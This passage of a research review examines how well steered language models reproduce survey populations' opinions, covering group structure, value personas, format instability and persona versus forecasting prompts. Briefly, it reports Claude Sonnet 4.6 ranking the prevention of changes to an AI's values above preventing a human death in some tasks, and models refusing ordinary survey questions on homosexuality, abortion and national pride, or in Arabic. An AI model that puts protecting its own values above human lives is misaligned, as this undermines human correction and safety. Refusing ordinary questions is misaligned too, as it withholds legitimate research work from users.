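With an ordinary average, success on one measure can offset failure on another, so the swapped model would score 0.64 despite confusing two of its three groups. With a geometric mean, a zero on any measure makes the total zero. But the geometric mean is unstable near the bottom of the scale, where a tiny change in the correlation can move the total from zero to a positive number, so small differences between low scores mean little.

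The structure measure also cannot detect when a model swaps the answers of two groups, such as A and C. Every pair of groups is still the right distance apart, so adaptability and structure are perfect. Accuracy drops only to 0.87, and the overall score is 0.95. A model could swap the answers of devout people and atheists and still score very well. Since this flaw can only inflate a model's score, low scores are more informative than high ones.

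### Machine bias

Real models do give less varied answers than the groups they simulate. In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) sorted WVS respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States into 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They had models answer four questions as members of these groups: how happy they were, where they stood politically from left to right, how often they attended religious services, and whether most people can be trusted. Each prompt was an interview in which the respondent had already given their age, sex and other details, and the model filled in the last answer.

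The main models were GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all since superseded. Most of their predictions were mediocre or worse on the team's own scale. They did worse than a simple statistical model using the same demographic traits, and only slightly better than survey answers shuffled at random. On happiness, groups differed less in Mixtral's answers than in the survey, with a median distance between two groups of 0.033 compared with 0.115.

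Because a model gave nearly everyone the same answer, it was accurate for the groups that happened to hold that opinion and inaccurate for the rest. In some cases, the distance between a group's opinion and the model's average answer explained over 90% of the variation in error. This distance mattered more than the group's demographic traits in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question.

Boelaert and colleagues call this "machine bias" to distinguish it from a consistent lean toward groups such as the educated or the young. The favoured groups change from topic to topic with no apparent logic. This makes the answers harder to correct afterwards, since a correction that improves answers about trust may worsen answers about happiness.

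### Differences in the wrong places

Da Silva and colleagues repeated the design with newer models: two versions of Gemma 4, two of Qwen3-VL, Llama 3.2 3B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with Mixtral for reference. Counting fine-tuned versions, the four questions and two ways of reading the answers, they had 164 combinations. Median accuracy was 0.832 and median structure was 0.060. Structure was the weakest of the three measures in 159 of the 164 combinations.

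Da Silva and colleagues compared the models with a rule that gives all the groups the same answer, the survey's response distribution averaged over groups. This rule matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164 combinations, and the models' median error was 56% larger than the rule's. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the rule uses the survey's true average and a model has to estimate it. It still shows that a model can reach an accuracy of 0.832 without distinguishing between groups.

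Greater variety in a model's answers did not help much. Excluding Mixtral and the fine-tuned versions, 43 of 52 combinations had smaller differences between groups than the survey did, and nine had larger ones. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. In the other eight, answers differed widely between groups, but not between the groups that differ in reality.

Some of the shortfall in structure is unavoidable because the survey groups are small. They average about 39 people, so the standard error on a yes-or-no question is about eight percentage points, and part of the difference between any two groups is chance that no model could reproduce. But chance does not explain scores near zero on every question. On religious attendance, GPT-5.6 Terra's overall score was 0.726, which requires a structure score of at least about 0.46. On happiness, where the groups differ less,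 the best overall score was 0.488, and sampling noise may account for more of the gap.

Terra's result is also a reason to doubt that the problem is permanent. Da Silva and colleagues compared it with archived answers from GPT-3, separately for men, women, each age band and other groups. Terra had the better structure score in 109 of 120 comparisons, but was closer to the survey's centre in only 54. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Still, Terra improved on the measure where models are weakest, and pooled scores would not have shown it. The other models in the study are mostly small, and 96 of the 164 combinations involve fine-tuned versions, so the median of 0.060 is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

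### Training toward one answer per country

Whether fine-tuning solves this problem depends largely on the training data. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) starts with 50 WVS questions. GPT-4 rewrites each one in several ways, a filter removes versions whose meaning has changed, and a further step swaps in synonyms. All versions of a question keep the same answer, and each culture has only one answer per question, averaged over people in one or two countries. On whether men make better political leaders than women, for example, the model for Arabic culture (Jordan and Iraq) learns "strongly agree" and the one for English-speaking culture learns "disagree".

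Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in this way for about six dollars and tested it mainly on tasks such as recognising offensive language, where it beat the original by 8.1%. These tasks don't measure whether a model's answers vary as a population's do. The training doesn't teach the model to vary its answers either, because the data contain no disagreement within a culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, add that WVS data for distinct cultures can overlap heavily, so training on them may also blur the differences between cultures.

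Da Silva and colleagues applied the method to their six newer open models, once for Germany and once for Mexico. Li and colleagues' Spanish data pool Mexicans with Argentines, so Da Silva and colleagues rebuilt the Mexican set using only Mexican respondents. None of the four test questions appeared in the training data. The results below compare each trained model with its original on groups within the target country.

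| | German training, in Germany | Mexican training, in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Change in match with the country's centre | −0.084 | +0.038 |
| Change in overall fidelity score | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| Median adaptability, before and after | 0.754, 0.496 | 0.616, 0.421 |
| Comparisons in which fidelity rose | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

The Mexican column illustrates the objection. Training brought the models' answers closer to the Mexican centre, and a study that measured only this would have reported a success. But the overall fidelity score did not rise. It changed by −0.010, which is too small to count as a loss, since repeating a single comparison with new random samples can shift its score by ten times as much. Structure hardly changed, while the differences between groups shrank.

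German training failed even by the simpler standard, because it moved answers away from the German centre. Training on single answers can cause this by pushing a model toward the same option for everybody. After German training, the smallest Qwen model gave nearly every group in the five countries the same answer on trust, one that only about 35% of respondents share.

Training on whole response distributions, as Cao and colleagues do, may cause less damage. When Da Silva and colleagues tried it on the same Qwen model, median fidelity rose from 0.259 to 0.330 and the match with the centre also improved. This result comes from one small model, whose training data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries.

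The evaluation uses only four questions and five countries, and its prompts and training data are in English. A model steered toward Mexico's values might do better if it answered in Spanish. The four questions also cover little of what people disagree about, and none concerns abortion, obedience or the role of women.

### Links between questions

Disagreements within a population are also correlated across questions. If the groups that value religion most also want respect for authority most, a faithful model should show the same link. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this with 193 WVS questions and ten groups: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives.

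The researchers compared two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small model from 2024. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of fine-tuned versions of the model, each trained on what members of one group had written on Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. The researchers sampled 500 answers to each question for each group and averaged them. For every pair of questions with ordered answers, they then calculated how strongly the average answers to the two questions were correlated across groups. They did the same with the survey data and scored the model by how closely its correlations agreed with the survey's.

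| | Agreement across questions | Agreement across topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Survey answers shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One random half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Noise in the survey can't explain the mismatch, because the last row shows that two halves of the real respondents agree almost perfectly. Both steered models are much closer to shuffled answers than to that level of agreement.

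When each question was scored separately, OpinionGPT came closer than the persona prompt to the real response distributions for eight of the ten groups. It also gave more varied answers, often more varied than people's, whereas the persona prompt made answers even more uniform than the unsteered model's. A researcher choosing between the two methods on the usual scores would therefore have picked OpinionGPT, which does worse on links between questions. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained versions diverge from one another, while a persona prompt uses the same model for every group.

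Both methods do so badly that how far they fall short matters more than which one does better. The test is also narrow. Each correlation rests on ten group averages, and the groups overlap, since a German woman of 60 belongs to several. The models never answered the questionnaire as one consistent person, so the test cannot show whether an individual who rejects abortion also tends to reject divorce. Nobody has yet run the test on a large recent model, though da Silva and colleagues' result for Terra gives some reason to expect that such a model would do better.

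### Why groups come out flat

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, trace the problem to how developers train models. Text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who is not blind. A persona prompt may therefore elicit outsiders' views of a group. They add that training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which discourages varied answers.

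To test this, they recruited 3,200 Americans and compared their written answers with those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B, all run in the summer of 2023. The models played 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

The models' answers about what it is like to have impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 23 of 24 comparisons for being white, perhaps because white Americans seldom write about it. Asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every model, identity and measure. Wang and colleagues sorted the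 answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually fell into only three.

The explanation about outsiders fits these results well. The one about likely text is less convincing. The standard training loss, like the one Cao and colleagues use, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real shares, so it does not by itself lead to uniform answers. The later tuning that turns a model into a helpful assistant is a more plausible cause. Wang and colleagues suspect it in the two GPT models, which gave especially uniform answers.

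Neither of their remedies was enough. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to what Black participants wrote, but not all the way. Raising the temperature makes the wording more random, but GPT-4's answers turned into nonsense before they were, by most measures, as varied as people's.

### Building personas from values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, by Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), offers a more hopeful diagnosis. A persona made from age, sex and education contains only indirect clues to what somebody values, so the model fills in the rest with stereotypes. Abels and colleagues give the model the values themselves.

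Each persona is based on a real respondent, drawn at random from a country's WVS sample, and that person's answers to the questions behind the cultural map. Another model turns each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", worded to imply no more than the answer does. Opposing homosexuality, for example, should not make the persona conservative about everything. The steered model then answers a new question as each persona, and the average of their answers is the prediction for the country.

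The team tried this on 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, with 35 other WVS questions. Nine of the ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, lie at the outer edge of the cultural map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. For most model-country pairs, value personas predicted the average answer with less error than naming the country or giving demographic traits. Accuracy improved most where models usually do worst, as in Ghana, which substantially narrowed the gap between well-represented and poorly represented countries. Sentences about values also worked much better than the same respondents' raw answers given as few-shot examples.

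The predictions still varied less than people's answers. Abels and colleagues therefore spread them out afterwards. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability for option *k* and *r<sub>k</sub>* is that option's position on the scale, the new probability is

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} \, e^{\beta r_k}$$

A *T* above 1 flattens the distribution, and *β* then tilts it until the average returns to its original value. Suppose a model gives the five options of a question 1%, 4%, 15%, 70% and 10%, for an average of 3.84. Flattening with *T* = 2 alone would lower the average to 3.58. Adding the tilt changes the shares to about 3%, 7%, 18%, 49% and 24% and keeps the average at 3.84. The team set *T* for each question using the other questions, and the spread of the corrected answers was much closer to that of people's answers.

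This answers the part of the objection about flattening, and does so on recent models. But the team scored its method on country averages and on the amount of variation, and neither measure would detect the swapped model in da Silva and colleagues' example. The correction only stretches a distribution, without regard to who holds which view. The personas are more promising because each one has a real person's combination of values, which might preserve both group differences and links between questions. Running the tests of da Silva and colleagues or of Williams and colleagues on the personas would show whether it does. The method also needs individual survey records from the target country, so it can extend an existing survey to new questions but cannot replace one.

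### Which uses need the whole pattern

For some purposes the average is enough. Someone who wants to rank countries by how justifiable their people find divorce needs only each country's average. A referendum forecast depends on the pooled response distribution, so it is unaffected if the model swaps the answers of young and old people. An assistant that gives a user one answer cannot display a distribution, though whether it should side with the majority is a separate dispute.

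The pattern is essential when the question is about groups. A party may want to know which voters it would lose over a policy, or a ministry whether a pension reform will divide the generations. A flattened model's answers would show agreement where there is none. A swapped model is more dangerous because its answers contain differences that look like findings. Research that builds scales from many questions also depends on the links between the answers. The cultural map is built from such links, so a researcher who rebuilt it from the answers of Williams and colleagues' steered models could not expect the same axes.

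Wang and colleagues also distinguish replacing people from supplementing them. They are most critical of using a model to describe what it is like to belong to a group, because only members have the standing to answer that. They see less harm in using one to label text, where identity made little difference to the answers, or to try out a study before recruiting participants. For brainstorming, which only needs a wide range of reactions, personas with no demographic traits did as well as demographic ones or better. Random personas, with details such as a cat's name and a favourite meal, usually gave the most variety.

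Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, propose a series of quality checks for deciding whether a planned use is viable before anyone pays for a large human survey. If the plan involves comparing groups, checking the pooled answers is not enough. Within the demographic categories they examined, da Silva and colleagues compared how well a model matched a category's centre with how faithfully it reproduced the differences inside that category. The rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.26 to 0.43, depending on the question and on how they read the answers.

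## The objection that survey answers do not show a stable position

A more basic objection is that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not measure anything about the model. The dispute over averages and patterns assumes that they do. Suppose a model answers "rather important" when the options run from most to least important, and "not very important" when they run the other way. It then has no single answer to compare with Jordan's. The gap before steering, the gap after it, and the share of the gap that steering appears to close would all depend on how the researchers laid out the question.

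Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They identify three assumptions behind survey tests of models. Stability means that a model's answers stay much the same when only the presentation changes. Extrapolability means that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will also match it on others. Steerability, in their sense, means that prompts can reliably get a model to answer from a particular culture's point of view. They tested all three on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411, leading models in 2024 and early 2025 that have since had successors.

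### Reversing the options

Khan and colleagues tested stability with 180 four-point questions from the WVS and Pew items that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues had used with Claude. All 180 had data from the same 15 countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Japan and Nigeria. The team put each question to the models with the options in ascending and in descending order, and told them to reply either with the option's number or with its full text. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which adjacent options are 0.33 apart.

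Changing only the order or the reply format often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of a step.

Comparing a model with a country on a single question would be unfair to the model, because a model that picks one option can only move in whole steps, while a country's average can move by any amount. The comparison is fairer over 180 questions, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. To shift the average by 0.114, a model has to move one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions, net of moves the other way. A tendency to favour whichever option comes first would produce a shift like this.

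People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites 2025 work in which rewording WVS questions and answers shifted models' replies in ways that resemble human response biases. Khan and colleagues did not measure how much people's answers would change if an interviewer reversed the options, so their result does not show that models are less stable than people.

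Meyer and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models, and *GYROval* (2026), by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, summarises the results. Such questionnaires often measure a trait with opposing statements, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I prefer to be alone". Agreement with the two kinds of statement was negatively correlated among people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated among models (+0.61 to +0.81), so a model that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Answering habits unrelated to content accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

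These figures describe differences between models and come from questionnaires other than the WVS. But they show how a steering method could appear to work by changing how readily a model agrees with statements in general, as may have happened with Czolgowski and Iyasele's Polish model.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability without asking about values. They had the five models judge 600 pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. They then varied the rating scale, the role given to the model, whether it rated letters singly or in pairs, and whether it had to give reasons. Of 24 combinations of a change and a cultural dimension, 14 produced a statistically significant shift. Asking for reasons had the largest effect. Some of the changes were less trivial than the team suggests. Their hiring manager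 worked for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", a phrase missing from the other two roles, and the role mattered most for long-term versus short-term orientation.

### From some issues to others

To test extrapolability, the team used the 24-question survey that Luther and Brown later gave to newer models. They divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer as a person from each of its 13 countries. They then sorted the countries into clusters, first using all six of the survey's cultural dimensions and then using every smaller set. When they used only one or two dimensions, the clusters matched the clusters from all six little better than chance. When they used most of the dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical clusters.

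Real people's answers gave much the same result, so the finding is a warning about questionnaires more than about models. What a country's people think about hierarchy is little guide to their attitude to saving for the future. Some of the rise toward 0.8 is automatic, since five of the six dimensions share most of their data with the full set. Each model also handled different countries, so some of the models' clusters may reflect which model answered. Besides the cultural map's lean toward easy topics, the finding is a further reason to doubt that steering a model to close the gap on the map's ten questions also closes it on the other 240 in the WVS.

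### How far steered models are from people

Khan and colleagues went back to the 180 questions for their steering test. One prompt told the model to imagine being a person from the target country and to convince others that its answers came from a typical person there. For the other, they used a program that searches automatically for a better prompt, with half of the questions and their real answers as material. They treated each set of answers as a point in space, with one dimension per question, and measured the straight-line distances between points:

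$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average distance between models and countries}}{\text{average distance between countries}}$$

The ratio was 6.14 with the standard persona prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. The lowest ratios for any single model were 5.66 and 1.38, respectively. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model steered toward it.

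The comparison probably scores countries and models differently. The source data give the share of each country's people who chose each option, so the team must have reduced each country to one number per question. They do not report how, but the natural choice is the average. The models picked single options. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a population choose the four options in order. The average is 0.33 on the 0-to-1 scale, but a model that gives the most popular answer scores 0, so it misses by 0.33. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by about √2 × 0.114, or 0.16. The model would therefore be about twice as far from the country as another country typically is, even though it chose the most popular answer. The error is smaller on questions where most people choose a middle option, but the difference in scoring could account for much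 of the 1.94.

Unstable answers cannot account for the ratio of 6.14, because even a model picking options at random would have a ratio between two and three. If countries typically differ by 0.16 on a question, a ratio of 6.14 puts the models about 0.99 away from them on a scale only 1 long. The models would have to be at the opposite end from nearly every country on nearly every question. Either the 0.114 is a measure of something other than differences on a typical question, or the two sets of answers were not on the same scale. Until this is resolved, the 6.14 should be given little weight.

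The team also report no ratio for unsteered models, which leaves open whether either prompt closed any of the gap.

### Valuing lives in different countries

One result that depends on the form of the question concerns the value of human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a different number in another. They used the choices to calculate "exchange rates" between lives. GPT-4o appeared to value lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence of deeply ingrained biases.

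Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders and three times, on two rating scales. The first had four points, from strongly preferring to save the person from country A to strongly preferring to save the person from country B. The second added a "No preference" midpoint. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

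This undermines the claim that GPT-4o trades lives at particular rates, since a model with such rates would have reason to use the rest of the scale. It doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless, because a model choosing at random would also have given all the countries about the same score on the four-point scale. Both results could be explained by a weak preference that shows only when the model has to choose, or by a trained habit of giving the safe answer whenever one is available.

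Neutral answers are common in other models as well. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depends, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time on questions about stated preferences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* still uses forced choices. It covers GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ranks countries by making each model choose which of two it trusts more or would rather see gain influence. The Center presents each pair in both orders to control for position effects, but it excludes refusals from the count.

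*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) kept the forced choice and varied the task around it. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 50, which included deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money and the rescue of animals. The models made these choices both with no stated purpose and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

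The rankings were broadly similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, largely because saving a life ranks above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, whatever the model is writing. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Human life was among the less stable topics. While writing the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a single death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions while writing the video script and for none during the other three tasks.

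A Reddit post and a school essay call for different voices, so changing the task is not a trivial change of format. Trhlik and colleagues' results are better evidence that the model's position varies with the situation than that its answers are random. In a related test on Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the ranking of countries in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, about what chance would produce. The condition with no stated purpose was one of the more unusual, so a default position measured without context may be a poor guide to how the model answers in use.

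### Retests on newer models

The closest retest of the cultural map is by Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They asked the map's ten questions of 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used ten wordings of the opening line in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), and also repeated one prompt ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question, they calculated

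$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{repeats} + \sigma_{prompts}}{\sigma_{models}}$$

The ratio adds the standard deviation of a model's answers over the repeats to that over the 30 prompts, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that a model's answers vary more across repeats and prompts than the models differ from one another, which happened in 49 of 117 cases. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of ten questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6's on only one, although the team could not fully measure chance variation in Claude's answers.

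The ratio compares the noise with the differences between models. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the denominator would be tiny and even slight noise would push the ratio above 1, though every model's distance from Jordan might be well established. For steering, it would be more relevant to compare the noise with the differences between countries, or with the change that steering produces.

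Distances on the map allow a rough comparison between the effects of changing the tone and naming a country. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units and Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. In Tao and colleagues' study, a persona prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries by 0.85 units and its distance from Jordan by 3.74. A change of tone can therefore shift some small models by more than GPT-4o's average improvement from naming a country, but the improvement for Jordan is too large to dismiss as an effect of tone.

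Nguyen and Ahmad still found the Western lean. In the neutral tone, all ten models they could place on the map fell in its self-expression half. They could not place the other two because Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, refused the question on national pride.

Steered answers also depend on the question format. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models predicted survey answers for people with given demographic traits. In a spot check on WVS questions, reversing the options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's predictions and 22.6% of Haiku's. On the American General Social Survey, it changed about 10% of each model's predictions, while rerunning the same prompt changed only 1.1% of Sonnet's and 2.6% of Haiku's. Most predictions stayed the same when the options were reversed,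 but enough changed to create or hide a modest steering effect.

Counting changed answers can also make a model look more erratic than it is. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first on 25 of Nguyen and Ahmad's 29 other prompts, but the standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 points on a ten-point scale.

### Stable rankings of countries

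The main evidence against this objection comes from Liu and colleagues, who shuffled the answer options, cut the number of formatting examples from five to three, and changed the percentages in those examples. After each change, they recalculated how well every model matched each of the 66 countries and correlated the new scores with the old. Correlations ranged from 0.966, for the older model Aya-23 with shuffled options, to 0.998 for GPT-5. A model that matched Canada better than Egypt in one format generally did so in the others.

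They also checked whether the models contradicted themselves on ten questions about gender equality, democracy and belief in God. GPT-3.5-turbo gave inconsistent answers about democracy and belief in God, while the other models were consistent on all three topics. The test is lenient because it has only ten questions and sorts answers into only two sides, but a model answering at random would usually fail it.

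These results are compatible with Khan and colleagues'. Each of Liu and colleagues' scores averages 144 questions. If a new format shifts the score on a typical question by 0.12 in a random direction, the average shifts by about 0.01 (0.12 divided by the square root of 144). That is small compared with the 0.11 spread in DeepSeek-R1's scores for different countries. Liu and colleagues also had models write out percentages, which can change slightly, whereas a single choice has to move a whole step.

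Correlation also ignores any shift common to all the countries, which matters more for steering. Suppose a model's scores for three countries are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.80 in one format, and 0.85, 0.81 and 0.75 in another. The correlation between the formats is a perfect 1, even though every score has fallen by 0.05. In Liu and colleagues' data, an English persona prompt raised the average score by only 0.013. A change of format could shift the scores by that much even when the correlation is high.

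Didenko and colleagues gave 224 short scenarios to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ranking remained stable when the team changed the role, topic, language or temperature, even though scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

A stable ranking of countries can come from a model without a stable position. A model that gave every option an equal share would produce the same ranking however the options were shuffled, because the ranking would depend only on how evenly each country's answers are spread across the options. Real models do better than that, but their scores still depend partly on how close a country is to the world average, so some of the stability comes from the countries' answers rather than from the model.

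### Testing steering in more than one format

What a steering study needs to establish is whether the improvement survives a change of format, even if the gap itself does not stay the same. Here is an invented example with one model and one country:

| Format | Gap before steering | Gap after steering | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in the usual order | 0.20 | 0.15 | 25% |
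| Options reversed | 0.26 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Reply in full text | 0.17 | 0.13 | 24% |

Without steering, the gap between the model's answers and the country's ranges from 0.17 to 0.26 depending on the format, so nobody can say exactly how far the model is from the country. But steering closes about a quarter of the gap in every format, and that result is sound. If the researchers had changed the format together with the steering, they could have reported that steering closed half the gap (from 0.26 to 0.13) or widened it by 18% (from 0.17 to 0.20).

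A sound test would therefore use the same formats for the steered and unsteered model and report how much of the gap with the population's answers steering closes in each. It would randomise the order of the options, as *Whose Norms?* (2026) recommends after finding that several models were sensitive to it. It would count neutral answers and refusals, since steering may change how often a model answers at all. Khan and colleagues want researchers to register their method in advance, which would prevent them from choosing the most flattering format afterwards. Nguyen and Ahmad ask for results from at least one alternative prompt.

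Tao and colleagues' persona test meets part of this standard because, for every model except GPT-3, they averaged answers over the same ten wordings before and after naming the country. Liu and colleagues used matching formats when they compared steering methods, but ran their robustness check only on unsteered models. Large improvements, such as GPT-4o's for Jordan, would probably still appear in a fuller check. Wedgwood and colleagues' persona prompt closed 6% of the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a small enough change to need a fuller check.

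## Whether a steered model adopts a population's values or predicts its answers

How much a prompt narrows the gap between a model's answers and a population's survey answers depends partly on the task it sets. "I am from Jordan" gives the user's origin without specifying whether it should affect the answer. "Answer as if you are from Jordan" is a persona prompt, which assigns the model a role. "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" is a forecasting prompt, which calls for a factual prediction about Jordanians.

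For factual questions, the difference between adopting a population's values and predicting its answers hardly matters. Wedgwood and colleagues give the example of whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive. The answer is the same whether she is the user, the model's role or the subject of the question. But if the question is whether divorce is justifiable, a model could predict that most Jordanians would give one answer, give a different answer when asked for its own view, and give one in between when playing a Jordanian.

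Researchers have nevertheless treated these framings as versions of one method. Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude used a forecasting prompt and Tao and colleagues used a persona prompt, yet both count as evidence on whether naming a country brings a model's answers closer to that country's. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers and found that some told the model to be a person, some described the person from outside, and some staged an interview. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) mixes the requests in a single prompt, which tells the model that it is "simulating a survey respondent", asks it to "predict how this person would answer", and then asks for "your answer".

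### Moving a long way and missing

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the framings using the same 101 questions and 13 language-country pairs as in their test of language alone. They left out questions that make little sense for a model, such as how healthy the respondent feels. They gave each of the four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) four kinds of prompt, including the language-only one, and collected 21,008 responses. They collected only one response for each combination of question, language-country pair, model and prompt, so they could not measure how much an answer varies by chance.

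The team calculated two quantities for each answer:

$$\text{shift} = d(R, B)$$

$$\text{movement toward the target} = d(B, H) - d(R, H)$$

*B* is the model's answer in English with no country named, *R* is its answer to the steering prompt, and *H* is the distribution of survey responses from people interviewed in the target language and country. The distance *d* is normalized Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation distance for unordered ones. Movement toward the target is the gap before steering, *d*(*B*, *H*), minus the gap after, *d*(*R*, *H*). It can't exceed the shift, *d*(*B*, *R*), because of the triangle inequality. It can be much smaller than the shift, or negative.

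Suppose 10, 50, 30 and 10 percent of a population choose options 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively, and the unsteered model picks option 1. The gap between the model's answer and the population's answers is 0.47.

| Steered answer | Shift | Gap after steering | Movement toward the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Option 3 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Option 4 | 1.00 | 0.53 | −0.07 |

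The smallest shift gives the closest match. A model that has learned only that this country is "more traditional" might jump to option 4 and end up further from the country's answer than it started.

How much GPT-5.4's average gap shrank depended on the prompt's framing. The gap fell from 0.343 to 0.336 when the prompt stated the user's country, from 0.344 to 0.313 with a persona prompt, and from 0.343 to 0.270 with a forecasting prompt. The starting figures differ slightly because the model gave usable answers to a slightly different set of questions each time. The table gives the share of the gap closed for all four models, with the average shift in brackets.

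| Model | User's country stated | Persona prompt | Forecasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% (0.166) | 9% (0.193) | 21% (0.261) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% (0.168) | 16% (0.216) | 20% (0.238) |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% (0.169) | 6% (0.216) | 11% (0.255) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% (0.150) | 6% (0.192) | 6% (0.209) |

Forecasting changed GPT-5.4's answers more, and more of that change was toward the target. Movement toward the target was 28% of the total shift with the forecast, compared with 16% with the persona and 4% when the prompt stated the user's country. The forecast also did better than the persona in all 13 language-country pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 of 13 for Qwen.

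Claude is the exception. The wording changed its answers, increasing their shift from 0.150 to 0.209 across the three framings, but the larger shift brought them no closer to the survey. The forecast came closer to the survey than the persona in only seven of 13 pairs, about what chance would give. Claude started with a smaller gap than GPT-5.4, so it had less room to improve, but Qwen started almost as close as Claude and still improved with forecasting.

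All the country prompts for non-English pairs were in the local language, while the baseline was in English, so these figures combine the effects of language and framing. Qwen's result is negative because the local language alone widened its gap by 0.034. Adding the user's country then narrowed the gap, but left it 0.007 wider than the baseline.

### Missing answers and single answers

The averages cover only the questions a model answered. GPT-5.4 and Qwen gave usable answers at least 96% of the time and Claude about 92%, but Gemini did so only 86% of the time with the persona prompt and 79% with the forecasting prompt, mostly because it refused questions in Arabic. Counting every missing answer as no movement would reduce Gemini's movement toward the target from 0.075 to 0.059 for forecasts and from 0.059 to 0.051 for personas, which would halve the advantage of forecasting. GPT-5.4's advantage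 would hardly change, so its result is more robust than Gemini's.

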